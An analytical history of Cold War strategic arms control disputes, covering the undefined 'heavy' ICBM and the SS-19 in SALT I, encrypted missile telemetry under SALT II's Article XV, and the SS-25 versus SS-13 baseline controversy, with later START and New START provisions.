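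Privacy made this danger worse because, as Muskie observed, people would sooner believe a specific charge than a general assurance that all was well. In 1975, for example, the American press reported that the Soviet Union had blinded American satellites, perhaps with lasers. Government analysts attributed the events to large fires at broken gas pipelines and did not raise the matter with Moscow. The Heritage Foundation countered that weather-satellite images showed no natural source and that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as that from a missile launch or a fire. It also noted that the sources were not at known Soviet test facilities, which counts against the laser explanation.

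The SCC was less useful when the parties agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the text meant. It discussed the SS-19 missile in 1975 without settling whether the missile was "heavy", and left the question to the SALT II negotiators.

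## The SS-19 and the undefined heavy missile

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing SS-11s, the light missiles that made up most of its land-based force, with the much larger SS-19. Neither government denied this, so the argument over whether the SS-19 was "heavy" was an interpretive disagreement, in which the parties accept the same facts but read the treaty differently.

### Article II and the fear of throw-weight

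Article II of the Interim Agreement bars each party from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for heavy ICBMs of later types, according to the text reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The United States had the SS-9 in mind, the largest Soviet missile of the time. In 1972 the Soviet Union had about 280 SS-9s and 955 SS-11s, according to Soviet archival figures published in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008). Since Article I already froze the number of silos, a ban on conversion would confine the SS-9 and its successors to the existing SS-9 silos.

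American planners worried about large Soviet missiles because their throw-weight could be used to carry several separately aimed warheads. One such missile could threaten several silos, so an attacker might destroy more missiles than it used. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the number of Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the SALT I talks. Americans saw the payload of the largest as a possible threat to their land-based missiles. By the late 1970s, many in Washington assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 missiles. With ten warheads each, those missiles would carry about two warheads for every American silo.

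Podvig's archival evidence suggests that this fear was exaggerated. A warhead must also land close to a hardened silo to destroy it, and Soviet missiles were less accurate than American intelligence believed. It estimated that half the warheads from the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, while the Soviet figure was roughly 350 to 430 metres. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union could barely match the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. But the throw-weight was real, and in 1972 nobody in Washington could know how quickly accuracy would improve.

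### How the definition failed

The American delegation proposed a fixed volume, in cubic metres, as the line between light and heavy missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), the Soviet delegation answered that no definition was necessary because both sides knew what the terms meant. This was reasonable for the missiles of 1972, since the SS-11 and the SS-9 were plainly different, but it did not establish how to classify a future missile that fell between them.

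On 19 May 1972 Kissinger (1972) told Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, that Moscow had listed the definition of a heavy missile among the issues still holding up an agreement. Nixon wanted the text finished by 24 May. A few days before that deadline, Smith reported in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* that his team was still pressing for a definition but that the Soviets were unlikely to agree. He thought the talks might end with a joint statement about silo size and an American statement about heavy missiles, which is what happened.

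Before that, in Moscow on 23 May, Nixon pressed Brezhnev to go further. He warned that without a limit on the missiles, a critic could tell the Senate that modernisation would allow the Soviet Union to double their size. Brezhnev agreed that neither silos nor missiles should grow significantly, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He even questioned the word "replacement" in the draft, because it might let a side substitute a more powerful missile for an old one. Kissinger answered that the two sides had settled that wording long before, and Nixon said that replacing a missile could not by itself increase its volume.

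Near the end of the meeting, Kissinger asked whether the two sides could now instruct their delegations to limit the size of both silo and missile. After about four minutes on the telephone, Brezhnev said he could reach only one colleague and proposed keeping the delegations' text for the time being, "the one that deals with silos only". He added that he and Nixon had agreed in principle, but the agreement never included a limit on missile size.

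On 25 May Kissinger accepted a Soviet draft that barred any increase in silo size, but Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko then replaced it with one that prohibited only "substantial" increases. Kissinger complained that Gromyko was withdrawing from an agreed position, and asked for a limit of 10 to 15 per cent. Leonid Smirnov, the deputy premier in charge of the arms industry, objected to being so specific and asked what they would do about an increase of 15½ per cent. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records this exchange, in which Kissinger also said that the United States had not insisted on a volume limit, though the two sides had discussed one.

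The two governments signed the next day. In an agreed statement, they pledged not to increase silo dimensions significantly, and Smith and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, confirmed that this meant no more than 10 to 15 per cent. On heavy missiles there was only the American statement. In it, the United States regretted that the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition and said it would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the biggest light missile then in service on either side. The statement gave no percentage for "significantly". The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed, so the statement did not bind Moscow.

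### Why the silo limit did not stop a larger missile

Brezhnev told the Americans "very irritably" that large missiles could not go into small holes (Aftergood, 2010, *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control*). Kissinger replied, correctly, that it was more complicated than that.

If the limit applied to each dimension separately, a silo could be made 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper, which would increase its volume by 52 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). A missile with 60 per cent more volume and the same proportions is only about 17 per cent longer and wider, so it would almost fit the enlarged silo with the same relative clearance as before.

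A silo is wider than its missile, so engineers could also fit a larger missile into the same silo by narrowing the gap. In March 1974 Brezhnev drew Kissinger a diagram of a silo to explain why a redesigned missile in an existing launcher did not count as new. Kissinger complimented the Soviet designers, who had "used the existing space with great skill", and Brezhnev pointed out that the Americans had also put the Minuteman III into an old silo.

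The SS-19 had over 60 per cent more volume than the SS-11, according to the Heritage Foundation. Podvig's archival data show how much more it could carry.

| | SS-11, improved versions | SS-19, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Development began | 1969–70 | 1970 |
| Load with one warhead | 1 megaton | 5.3 megatons |
| Load with several warheads | Three of 0.22 megatons, not separately aimed | Six of 0.4 megatons, separately aimed |
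| Distance from target within which half the warheads land | 960–1,200 metres | 650 metres |

The SS-19 carried several warheads, with almost four times the total explosive power of the SS-11. Yield is only a rough guide to weight, but a difference this large leaves little doubt that the SS-19 had a far higher throw-weight. Its yield was still lower than that of most SS-9s, which carried a single 20-megaton warhead. The SS-19 therefore fell into the gap that the negotiators had left between light and heavy missiles. The Soviet Union had 60 SS-19s in 1975 and 360 by 1984.

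### Deception or a known gap

Critics in the United States believed that the Soviets had deceived the Americans. The Heritage Foundation wrote that American negotiators had thought both sides accepted the general meaning of "heavy", and that so large an increase defied the purpose of the talks on heavy ICBMs. By the standard in the American statement, the SS-19 was heavy, and putting it into SS-11 silos would have violated Article II.

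The State Department, by contrast, wrote in the 1979 report printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the size of the SS-19 was "not a violation" of the agreement. It explained that the United States had raised the missile in early 1975 to stress how important the distinction between light and heavy missiles was to both the existing agreement and the one being negotiated. Kissinger had already conceded the legal point in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of March 1974, where he told Brezhnev that the Soviet Union was developing four new missiles and that this did not violate the agreement.

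The Soviet leadership almost certainly knew in 1972 that larger missiles were coming. Work on the SS-19 had begun about two years before Smirnov argued with Kissinger about percentages, and a man in his position almost certainly knew about it. The sudden retreat from a full ban on larger silos also suggests that someone in Moscow had checked the draft against Soviet plans. This evidence supports the critics' belief that the vagueness helped the Soviet Union and that Soviet negotiators deliberately protected it.

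Deception is harder to show, since the Soviets had openly rejected the American definition. The Heritage Foundation's claim that the Americans thought they had an understanding is hard to reconcile with Smith's message before the summit or with the opening words of the American statement. A later message from Smith shows that the American delegation had drafted those words by 23 May.

The critics' best evidence is a conversation on 23 May, which they could not have read about at the time. Brezhnev told Nixon that he accepted modernisation "without replacing small missiles with bigger ones" and without significant growth in the missile itself. If he meant it, the two leaders briefly shared the purpose that the SS-19 later defeated, which would strengthen the case for circumvention. But Brezhnev left the limit on missiles out of the text at the same meeting, and the Americans signed without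 it three days later. He may have been insincere, or he may not have understood his own missile programme until his colleagues explained it to him. He said at the meeting that the experts in Helsinki knew the finer points better than he did, and his attack on the word "replacement" would have been strange for someone trying to protect a replacement missile.

It is therefore safest to say that the Soviet Union used a loophole that both sides had seen before they signed.

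### What Congress heard

Nixon had told Brezhnev that members of Congress would examine every line for signs of a Soviet advantage. The administration sounded more confident about heavy missiles when it presented the agreement to them than the record justified. On 15 June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress at the White House that the agreement prohibited converting light ICBMs into heavy ones, and that "verifiable provisions and criteria", specifically the limit on silos, supported this prohibition. Each part of that was true, but a listener could easily have concluded that the silo limit would keep light missiles light. Kissinger had told Brezhnev three weeks earlier that the matter was more complicated.

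But the administration did not hide the disagreement. The White House released the American position as a unilateral statement, including its complaint that the Soviet delegation would not accept a definition. Smith told the Senate Armed Services Committee why the Soviets had refused one. Kissinger warned at a press briefing on 15 June that the Soviets would endanger the countries' new relationship if they used "legalistic interpretations", or the absence of specified numbers, to challenge the American position. The threat was political because the United States had no legal remedy. When the SS-19 appeared, senators who remembered the assurances better than the qualifications had some reason to feel cheated, though much of their grievance was with their own government.

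### The line drawn in SALT II

The definition took several more years to settle. In November 1975, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed it as unresolved, although American officials expected to resolve it before the treaty was signed.

The final text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), defined a heavy ICBM by weight instead of volume. An ICBM was heavy if either its launch-weight or its throw-weight was greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed at signing. Agreed statements specified what to include in each weight, and a further note specified when a device for releasing re-entry vehicles counted towards the throw-weight. The treaty kept the ban on converting light launchers.

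The negotiators also clarified the rule on silos. Neither side could increase a silo's internal volume by more than 32 per cent over its original size, whether by making it wider, deeper or both. For silos already in operation, "original" meant the dimensions on 26 May 1972. Making a silo 15 per cent wider and no deeper increases its volume by about 32 per cent, since 1.15 × 1.15 is about 1.32. The volume limit ended any argument about whether the old percentage applied to each dimension or to the silo as a whole.

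The SS-19 was the heaviest light missile in service in 1979, so the missile that had provoked the complaint set the limit. It was therefore light by definition, and the Soviet Union could keep every one it had deployed. Either side could also make its one permitted new type of light ICBM as heavy as the SS-19. The United States gained that right and a limit that would not rise when the next Soviet missile appeared.

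The Soviet Union also kept its silos for heavy missiles, which by then increasingly held the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9. The United States had no modern heavy missiles and could neither convert its light launchers nor build more fixed ones, so the treaty in effect preserved a Soviet monopoly. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny, one of the American SALT negotiators, later put the Soviet advantage in throw-weight at about three and a half to one. Critics attacked SALT II for leaving that advantage largely intact.

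## Encrypted telemetry and a ban that rests on judgment

The SALT II negotiators defined heavy missiles by weight, which settled what the term meant but made compliance harder to check. American analysts estimated missile weights largely from telemetry, and the Soviet Union began encrypting part of it in the mid-1970s. SALT II allowed some encryption, but the two governments never agreed on how much.

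### Weighing a missile by radio

A missile on a test flight transmits dozens of measurements at once, each on its own channel. Its designers know which channel carries which measurement and how to convert each signal into units of pressure, temperature or flow, but an eavesdropper knows neither, as Brandwein explained in *Telemetry Analysis*, a secret CIA article of 1964. Listening posts usually missed the start of a flight because the missile was still below their horizon. *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story* (Bernard, 2004) quotes a National Security Agency researcher who called the raw data "noisy, degraded, incomplete".

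Analysts began by looking for acceleration. A rocket engine's thrust stays roughly constant while the missile burns propellant and becomes lighter, so the missile accelerates along a predictable curve:

a = K₂ / (K₁ − t)

Here a is the acceleration and t is the time since ignition. K₁ is the missile's weight at ignition divided by the rate at which it burns propellant, and K₂ is the thrust divided by the same rate. A trace with this shape probably shows acceleration. If small disturbances in it also appear in a second trace, the second trace probably shows combustion chamber pressure. Engine shutdown helps identify more channels, because the pressure in the propellant lines drops to zero in less than a second, while the pump turbine takes four to eight seconds to stop.

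The acceleration curve also shows how the missile's weight is divided. In Brandwein's example, the first stage shuts down after 100 seconds. The second ignites five seconds later and burns for 145 seconds, until second 250. If the analyst extends the curve beyond shutdown, the acceleration becomes infinite at second 308, when the missile's weight would reach zero. Because the engine uses propellant at a steady rate, these times are proportional to weights. The empty second stage and payload together therefore weighed as much as 58 seconds' worth of propellant, or 40 per cent of what the stage burned (58 ÷ 145). This sets an upper limit on the payload's weight.

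To turn such ratios into tonnes, analysts need the actual size of some part of the missile. Propellant sloshes in its tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the missile's acceleration. A pipe that carries propellant past the lower tank vibrates like an organ pipe, and its pitch indicates its length, and so the tank's. Level sensors show how fast each tank empties, which helps to identify the propellants. From these measurements, analysts can calculate the flow rate in tonnes per second. Multiplying it by K₁ for the first stage gives the launch-weight. Subtracting the estimated weight of the empty last stage from the weight left at shutdown gives roughly the throw-weight. Each step relies on the one before, and Brandwein warned that one wrong conclusion would lead to others.

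When telemetry is encrypted, a listening post still receives the signal but cannot read the measurements. In *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (1979), Robinson quoted an American official as saying that the Soviet Union used a one-time code that was all but impossible to decipher. The official said that without the fuel-flow data, for example, the missile's range, launch-weight and throw-weight would be hard to determine.

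### The rule in Article XV

The 1972 agreements let the parties conceal most of this information, because they banned deliberate concealment only of matters covered by their own provisions, which set no limits on missile weights. Harris concluded in *Breakout*, a 1970s Rand Corporation draft, that the parties had virtually no legal duty to leave other data open to view.

SALT II limited launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of re-entry vehicles. It also treated a missile as a new type if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Telemetry was now relevant to many provisions, and the negotiators added a common understanding about it to Article XV. The understanding, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, lets each party transmit telemetry however it likes, including in code, but neither may engage in "deliberate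 denial of telemetric information", for example by encryption, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

Encryption was therefore legal or illegal depending on its effect on the other side. The negotiators did not list the channels that had to stay readable, limit the share that could be encrypted, or name anyone to decide.

They also left some doubt about whether motive mattered. An agreed statement to the same article defines deliberate concealment as measures taken deliberately to hinder or impede verification. On its most natural reading, the telemetry clause is violated whenever a party deliberately withholds data and verification suffers, whatever the party's purpose. A government that encrypted telemetry from a missile test to protect the secret of the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit, and hid the throw-weight as a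 side effect could claim innocence under the agreed statement but would probably have broken the telemetry clause. The negotiators foresaw something like this, since Article XVII let the SCC consider cases of "unintended impeding".

### Why the negotiators left it vague

For several years American negotiators could not say the word "telemetry" to their Soviet counterparts, because it touched on secret intelligence methods. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) reports that a Soviet negotiator eventually brought it up. The matter became urgent after 29 July 1978, when the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest missile.

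Accounts differ on what Washington then demanded. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny recalled the American position as "No encryption, period". The Washington Post reported that the United States never proposed a total ban, mainly because its negotiators argued that Moscow would not accept one.

Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Gromyko worked on the wording in Geneva that December. Gromyko said that the Soviet draft created a real obligation and that the SCC could consider disputes about it. But he had not yet conceded that withholding telemetry could impede verification at all, Vance reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978). The next day Vance told Gromyko privately that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. According to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to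 President Carter* (1978), Gromyko did not contradict him and promised to recommend the language to the Politburo.

On 21 December, during these talks, the Soviet Union encrypted another SS-18 test. In January Washington told Moscow that this test was an example of what the new rule would prohibit. Burt (1979), in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, reported that Moscow had not replied by the end of the month. The United States had now given two examples of encryption it considered unacceptable, but Soviet silence was weak evidence that Moscow agreed.

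In *SALT Shakers*, Steven Miller gave two reasons for the vague wording. Both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and a more specific limit would have required the United States to disclose what its intelligence services could do. Listing the channels American negotiators needed would have shown Soviet engineers which signals American analysts could identify and how they used them.

Rowny called the result a "Catch 22". The Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the treaty's provisions, he said, but then refused to put what the Americans wanted into those provisions. The rule did allow the Soviets to encrypt data on accuracy, as he complained, but he went too far in calling it meaningless, because the provisions covered both weights, the number of re-entry vehicles and the type of propellant.

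Critics also worried that the Soviet Union could get around the rule. American officials told Robinson that it was developing a capsule that could record telemetry on board and parachute to the ground, leaving nothing to intercept. They thought the draft treaty did not specifically prohibit this. The signed text gives encryption as only one example of "deliberate denial", so it arguably covered the capsule too. But the Soviet Union could have replied that the clause concerned only information it chose to transmit.

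### The increase in encryption and the American finding

Soviet encryption rose sharply around 1981. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, told the Washington Post that in his "subjective view" the Soviets increased it when the United States made clear it would not ratify the treaty. If he was right, they may have been responding to a weaker obligation rather than hiding a particular violation.

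Officials told the Washington Post that encryption was most extensive on the SS-25, a single-warhead missile first tested in 1983. James Hackett's *Violating SALT* (Heritage Foundation, 1984) reported that the Soviets had encrypted more than 90 per cent of the missile's test data, but it gave no source for the figure and did not explain whether it referred to channels, flight time or something else. The Heritage Foundation was campaigning against Soviet treaty violations, so the number is best treated as an indication that encryption was heavy.

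The Reagan administration's January 1984 fact sheet, published by the Reagan Library, called the SS-25 only a "probable" violation of the limit on new types but stated its finding on encryption without qualification. That is surprisingly firm for a rule with no agreed threshold. The dates also weaken the charge of a legal violation before 1981. The legal duty did not cover the SS-18 tests of 1978, because the two leaders had not yet signed SALT II, and it lapsed at about the time encryption increased. The published evidence is therefore strongest for the years when only a political commitment remained.

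The two sides discussed the matter in the SCC. Gertz (1985) described the exchanges in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, drawing on a secret American report from 1984. When American officials asked why the Soviet Union had concealed data from an SS-25 test, the Soviet commissioner denied that it had. He added that neither side was strictly obliged to observe SALT II, because the United States had never ratified it. He then asked the Americans to specify which information they could not pick up. They refused, because the answer would have revealed the limits of their equipment.

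The Soviet request was legally reasonable, since a government accused of impeding verification can fairly ask what it has impeded. It was also a good way to collect intelligence. The United States could have listed the measurements it needed without saying which ones its receivers had missed, but even that list would have shown Soviet engineers what to hide or falsify.

### Could any level of encryption have been shown to comply?

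To prove that its encryption was lawful, the Soviet Union would have had to show that the United States could check every limit in the treaty using the unencrypted channels and everything else it could observe. But only the United States knew what it could observe, and even its own officials disagreed about what they needed. Some told Burt that CIA director Stansfield Turner had exaggerated the importance of the test data.

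The share of encrypted data would not have settled the question either. If a missile transmits on 50 channels, encrypting 90 per cent of them leaves five readable. Those five might be enough to estimate the missile's weight if they carried acceleration, fuel flow and tank levels, and encrypting only those five could hide it. The Soviet Union also could not have cleared itself by promising that the encrypted channels carried only accuracy data, because outsiders could not check them.

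Whether encryption impeded verification could also change without any change in Soviet conduct. In early 1979 the United States lost its listening posts in Iran, which it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests constantly. Encryption that had been tolerable while those posts operated might have impeded verification once they were gone.

The telemetry clause was clear only in extreme cases. A flight with no encryption could not have broken it by encryption, and a fully encrypted flight of a new missile almost certainly would have, unless the United States had another source for the same data. According to Gertz, the secret report said that the United States normally had no such source for the SS-25 and two other new missiles. The treaty also prohibited impeding verification as well as preventing it. An estimate of throw-weight that may be wrong by 10 per cent cannot show whether a missile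 is within a 5 per cent margin, even if the analyst has a fair idea of the missile's size. The United States could therefore complain about encryption and still claim to know that the SS-25 was too heavy to be a modified older missile, a claim the Soviet Union disputed.

The American finding about the SS-25 was probably right if encryption was nearly as heavy as officials and the Heritage Foundation described. But it rested on the United States' judgment of its own needs, and American negotiators had conceded in 1979 that the rule would require a "judgment call". Miller pointed out that encryption, unlike a completed missile test, was easy to correct, since the Soviet Union could encrypt less next time. Because SALT II never entered into force, however, the two sides never developed a shared practice that might have shown how large a reduction in encryption was enough.

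### START and New START

START replaced the judgment with a broad ban. Article X of the 1991 treaty required each side to broadcast the telemetry from its missile tests and, with limited exceptions, prohibited encryption. It also prohibited jamming and the use of ejectable capsules, which closed the gap that had worried American officials in 1979. Analysts can recognise an encrypted channel without reading it, so either side could now identify a breach without explaining which data it needed.

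The parties also had to exchange magnetic tapes of all the telemetry broadcast during the designated flight tests, as Bernard (2016) describes in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War*. The tapes supplied data that listening posts had missed because of distance, noise or the horizon.

A ban on encryption does not guarantee that the other side can receive the signal. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, recommended in *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990) that the Soviets at least maintain their existing transmission power and signal characteristics. The United States also had secrets to protect, so in another memorandum the NRO recommended exempting telemetry from space payloads once they had separated from their rockets. In some respects it would have preferred an exemption from launch onwards, but it recognised that this might let the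 Soviet Union develop weapons covertly.

New START, which entered into force in February 2011, provided for a much narrower exchange of telemetry than START. START had capped the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles, but New START's central limits were on the numbers of missiles, bombers, launchers and warheads, which the parties could check without calculating throw-weight. Article IX provided for exchanging telemetry "by mutual agreement" on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. Each year the two governments had to decide in the treaty's consultative commission how many of the previous year's launches to include.

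This arrangement required both sides to meet. Russia declared the treaty suspended in February 2023 and would not meet in 2024 to discuss the launches of 2023, so no telemetry was exchanged that year. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* rejected the suspension as legally invalid and found that Russia had violated Article IX by refusing to discuss and agree on how many launches to exchange telemetry on. Either government could judge compliance with that obligation without knowing anything about the other's receivers. The treaty expired in February 2026.

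## The SS-25 and a disputed baseline

The SALT II limit on new missiles was open to dispute, though less obviously than the telemetry clause, because the negotiators expressed it in percentages but gave no starting values for existing missiles. Whether the treaty allowed the Soviet SS-25 depended on how much an older missile, the SS-13, could carry, and the two governments disagreed about that.

### The 5 per cent rule

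The Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types of ICBM. According to The Washington Post, the Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each. The United States could build its planned MX missile, and the Soviet Union could build a new missile with either one warhead or several. Ralph Earle later called the rule only "a gesture" towards the limits on missile quality that Washington had wanted.

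*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* compared each missile with those the parties had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. A missile was a new type if it differed by more than 5 per cent in size or weight, or if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant (liquid or solid) in any stage. Reductions counted as well as increases, except when a missile was lighter because it carried fewer re-entry vehicles or decoys.

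For the one new type that each side could build, the negotiators set the starting values as those at the missile's 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. Over the last twelve of those launches, no measurement could vary by more than 10 per cent from one flight to another. Older missiles had only the cut-off date. The two governments agreed on a data base that listed how many weapons each side had but not what the missiles weighed, so the United States had to apply a 5 per cent margin to its own estimate of each old Soviet missile.

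### Why the Soviet Union chose the SS-13

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-24, a solid-fuel missile with ten warheads, in October 1982 and notified the United States that this was its one new type. The first successful test of the SS-25, a smaller solid-fuel missile that carried one warhead and could be launched from a truck, followed in February 1983. Moscow described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s.

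The Soviet Union probably had legal reasons for presenting the SS-25 as an improved version of the SS-13. *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, a State Department memorandum (Timbie 1985), listed three earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of similar size: the SS-13, the SS-16 and the SS-20. The Soviet Union could not present the new missile as an improved SS-16 because it had promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. The SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile and not an ICBM, which left only the SS-13.

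The SS-13 was also the missile the United States knew least about. In *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Arkin, Burrows and colleagues (1986) counted only about 60 deployed. In *SALT Shakers*, Steven Miller cited the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT, which had reported that American intelligence on the SS-13 was less solid than on newer and more important Soviet missiles. Most of the SS-13's test flights had taken place when telemetry analysis was young. Analysts could collect more data on the SS-25 with each new test, but they could not record the SS-13's past flights again.

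The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 per cent above the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. The Soviet Union would not disclose the specifications of either missile, so outsiders could not check his claim.

Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that some analysts thought the imprecise definition of a new type might leave a loophole for the SS-25. Miller disagreed, saying, "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." He was closer to the truth, since both governments accepted the 5 per cent margin and argued about the weights. But the definition of throw-weight was not perfectly clear. It included any device for targeting a re-entry vehicle, but not the missile's last rocket stage. If an old missile aimed its single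 warhead by steering the last stage, the two sides could disagree about whether the guidance equipment counted. The Washington Post wrote only that Akhromeyev had cited "technicalities", and this ambiguity may have been one of them.

### How a wrong baseline changes the result

Underestimating an old missile's throw-weight by about as much as the permitted increase is enough to make a compliant modernised version look like a breach. Suppose the old missile has a throw-weight of 600 kilograms and a modernised version may have up to 630. If the other side's analysts estimate the old missile at 570 kilograms, 5 per cent too low, and measure the new one correctly at 630, they will calculate an increase of 10.5 per cent (630 ÷ 570 ≈ 1.105) and report a forbidden new type. They would do the same even if the missile had not changed, because 600 is 5.3 per cent more than 570.

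The error would have had to be much larger for the SS-25 to comply with the treaty. If the Americans had estimated its throw-weight correctly, at 1.5 times their figure for the SS-13, the SS-13's actual throw-weight would have had to be at least 43 per cent above their estimate (1.5 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.43). If they had made errors of equal size in both directions, as Akhromeyev suggested, they would have had to underestimate the SS-13 and overestimate the SS-25 by a factor of about 1.2 each. Errors of that size are possible for an obscure missile from the 1960s but less likely for the SS-25, which American sensors observed repeatedly, although the Soviet Union encrypted much of its telemetry.

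### The half-throw-weight charge

The United States also had a fallback argument. Under SALT II, if a missile of an existing type carried a single re-entry vehicle and a device for targeting it, the re-entry vehicle had to weigh at least half of the throw-weight. If it weighed less, the missile could in principle lift a second re-entry vehicle of the same weight, and its owner could quickly convert the missile to carry several warheads.

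In a January 1984 report, published by the Reagan Library, the United States argued that even if the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, it broke this rule. The evidence was "the one test for which data are available". One test would have been enough legally, because the rule prohibited flight-testing such a missile as well as deploying it, but it was a weak basis for measuring the ratio. The administration did not publish the ratio, but an example shows how sensitive it was to measurement error. If analysts estimate the re-entry vehicle at 450 kilograms and the throw-weight at 1,000, the ratio is 45 per cent and the missile is illegal. If the re-entry vehicle is really 10 per cent heavier than estimated and the throw-weight 10 per cent lower, the ratio is 55 per cent (495 ÷ 900) and the missile is legal.

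The two charges were also incompatible. The half-throw-weight rule covered only existing types, so it did not apply to the SS-25 if the missile was a new type, as Washington believed. The fact sheet therefore stated the throw-weight charge conditionally. Reagan's covering letter, however, listed "a rule concerning ICBM modernization", evidently this one, among the provisions that the Soviet Union was violating, and listed the limit on new types among the probable violations. The letter thus stated the throw-weight charge more firmly than the new-type charge, although the throw-weight charge rested on a single test and on a Soviet claim that the administration rejected.

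START later replaced the ban with a counting rule for new types. Under the text published by Equipo Nizkor, a new missile with one re-entry vehicle could count as carrying more. The parties were to divide 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, and round down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a re-entry vehicle of 150 kilograms would count as having at least two warheads (400 ÷ 150 ≈ 2.7). Testing a light re-entry vehicle could therefore use up more of a country's warhead allowance instead of leading to a dispute about cheating.

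### From "probable violation" to violation

In January 1984, the administration called the SS-25 a "probable violation" and described the evidence as "somewhat ambiguous". On 1 February 1985, Reagan dropped the qualification and told Congress that the Soviet Union had violated the limit (Reagan Library, 1985). Five days later, a secret White House directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), gave the reason as "convincing evidence gathered from two years of Soviet testing". According to Gertz (1986), a later American report referred to more than 20 flights and called the SS-25 "a completely different missile".

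These flights improved the American estimate of the SS-25 but not the estimate of the SS-13, on which the Soviet defence also depended. The administration may have re-examined its old SS-13 data, but neither document mentions it. The firmer finding was still reasonable if most of the earlier doubt had concerned the SS-25, as it might have after a single year of partly encrypted tests. The directive repeated the half-throw-weight charge without saying whether any later test had confirmed it. It also ordered further study of whether the SS-25 broke the ban on the SS-16, which suggests that some officials suspected the missile derived from the SS-16 rather than the SS-13. In March 1985 Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam forwarded Timbie's memorandum to his superior, remarking that there was "considerable confusion on this subject".

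Officials soon spoke with less caution. In June 1985 Reagan said that the Soviet Union could not correct this violation, and he reserved the right to respond with a second new American type. The United States was already developing one, a small missile called Midgetman, but its first flight was far off. In October Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25 and called it an "unquestionable violation" of Soviet assurances under SALT II, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. By June 1986 he counted 72 of the missiles, "each one a violation of the SALT agreement". His earlier reference to assurances was more accurate, because SALT II was only a political commitment by the time of the SS-25's first test.

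### The declared figures and the design history

Under START the two governments exchanged the missing data in a memorandum that listed the technical characteristics of their missiles. The throw-weights usually quoted from it are 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, an increase of 67 per cent, which is more than the 50 per cent that the United States had alleged. The SS-25 would have counted as a modernised SS-13 only if the older missile's throw-weight had been at least 952 kilograms.

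The Soviet Union had little reason to declare a false figure for the SS-13. START capped each side's combined throw-weight at 3,600 tonnes, which gave both governments a motive to understate their missiles' figures. But even with 60 SS-13s in service, declaring 600 kilograms instead of 952 would have saved only about 21 tonnes, or 0.6 per cent of the limit. Understating the SS-25 would have been more useful, since the Soviet Union had 288 of them by 1991, but then the real gap between the two missiles would have been even wider than the declared one.

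The Soviet claim could still hold only if START and SALT II counted different equipment. If SALT II's definition included parts of the SS-13 that the later figure leaves out, the gap would shrink. This explanation seems unlikely, because those parts would have had to weigh about 350 kilograms, more than half of everything the missile was declared to carry.

The design history also favours the American side. *RT-2PM*, a guide to the missile by the Federation of American Scientists, traces the SS-25 to the line of mobile missiles that included the SS-16 and the SS-20. The Soviet government approved its development in July 1977, almost two years before SALT II was signed. The guide gives its payload as 1,000 to 1,200 kilograms and reports an American contention that it had twice the throw-weight of the SS-13. The legal test, however, compared measurements, not ancestry, so even a missile designed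 from scratch would have been an existing type if all its measurements had stayed within 5 per cent of an old one's.

Soviet practice gave the claim only weak support. Crews fired at least three SS-25s from a modified SS-13 silo, as Moscow might have wanted if the new missile were to replace the SS-13. But when the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25 in 1985, it retired SS-11s to make room. Arkin and colleagues wrote that the United States apparently no longer believed that the SS-25 was replacing the SS-13.

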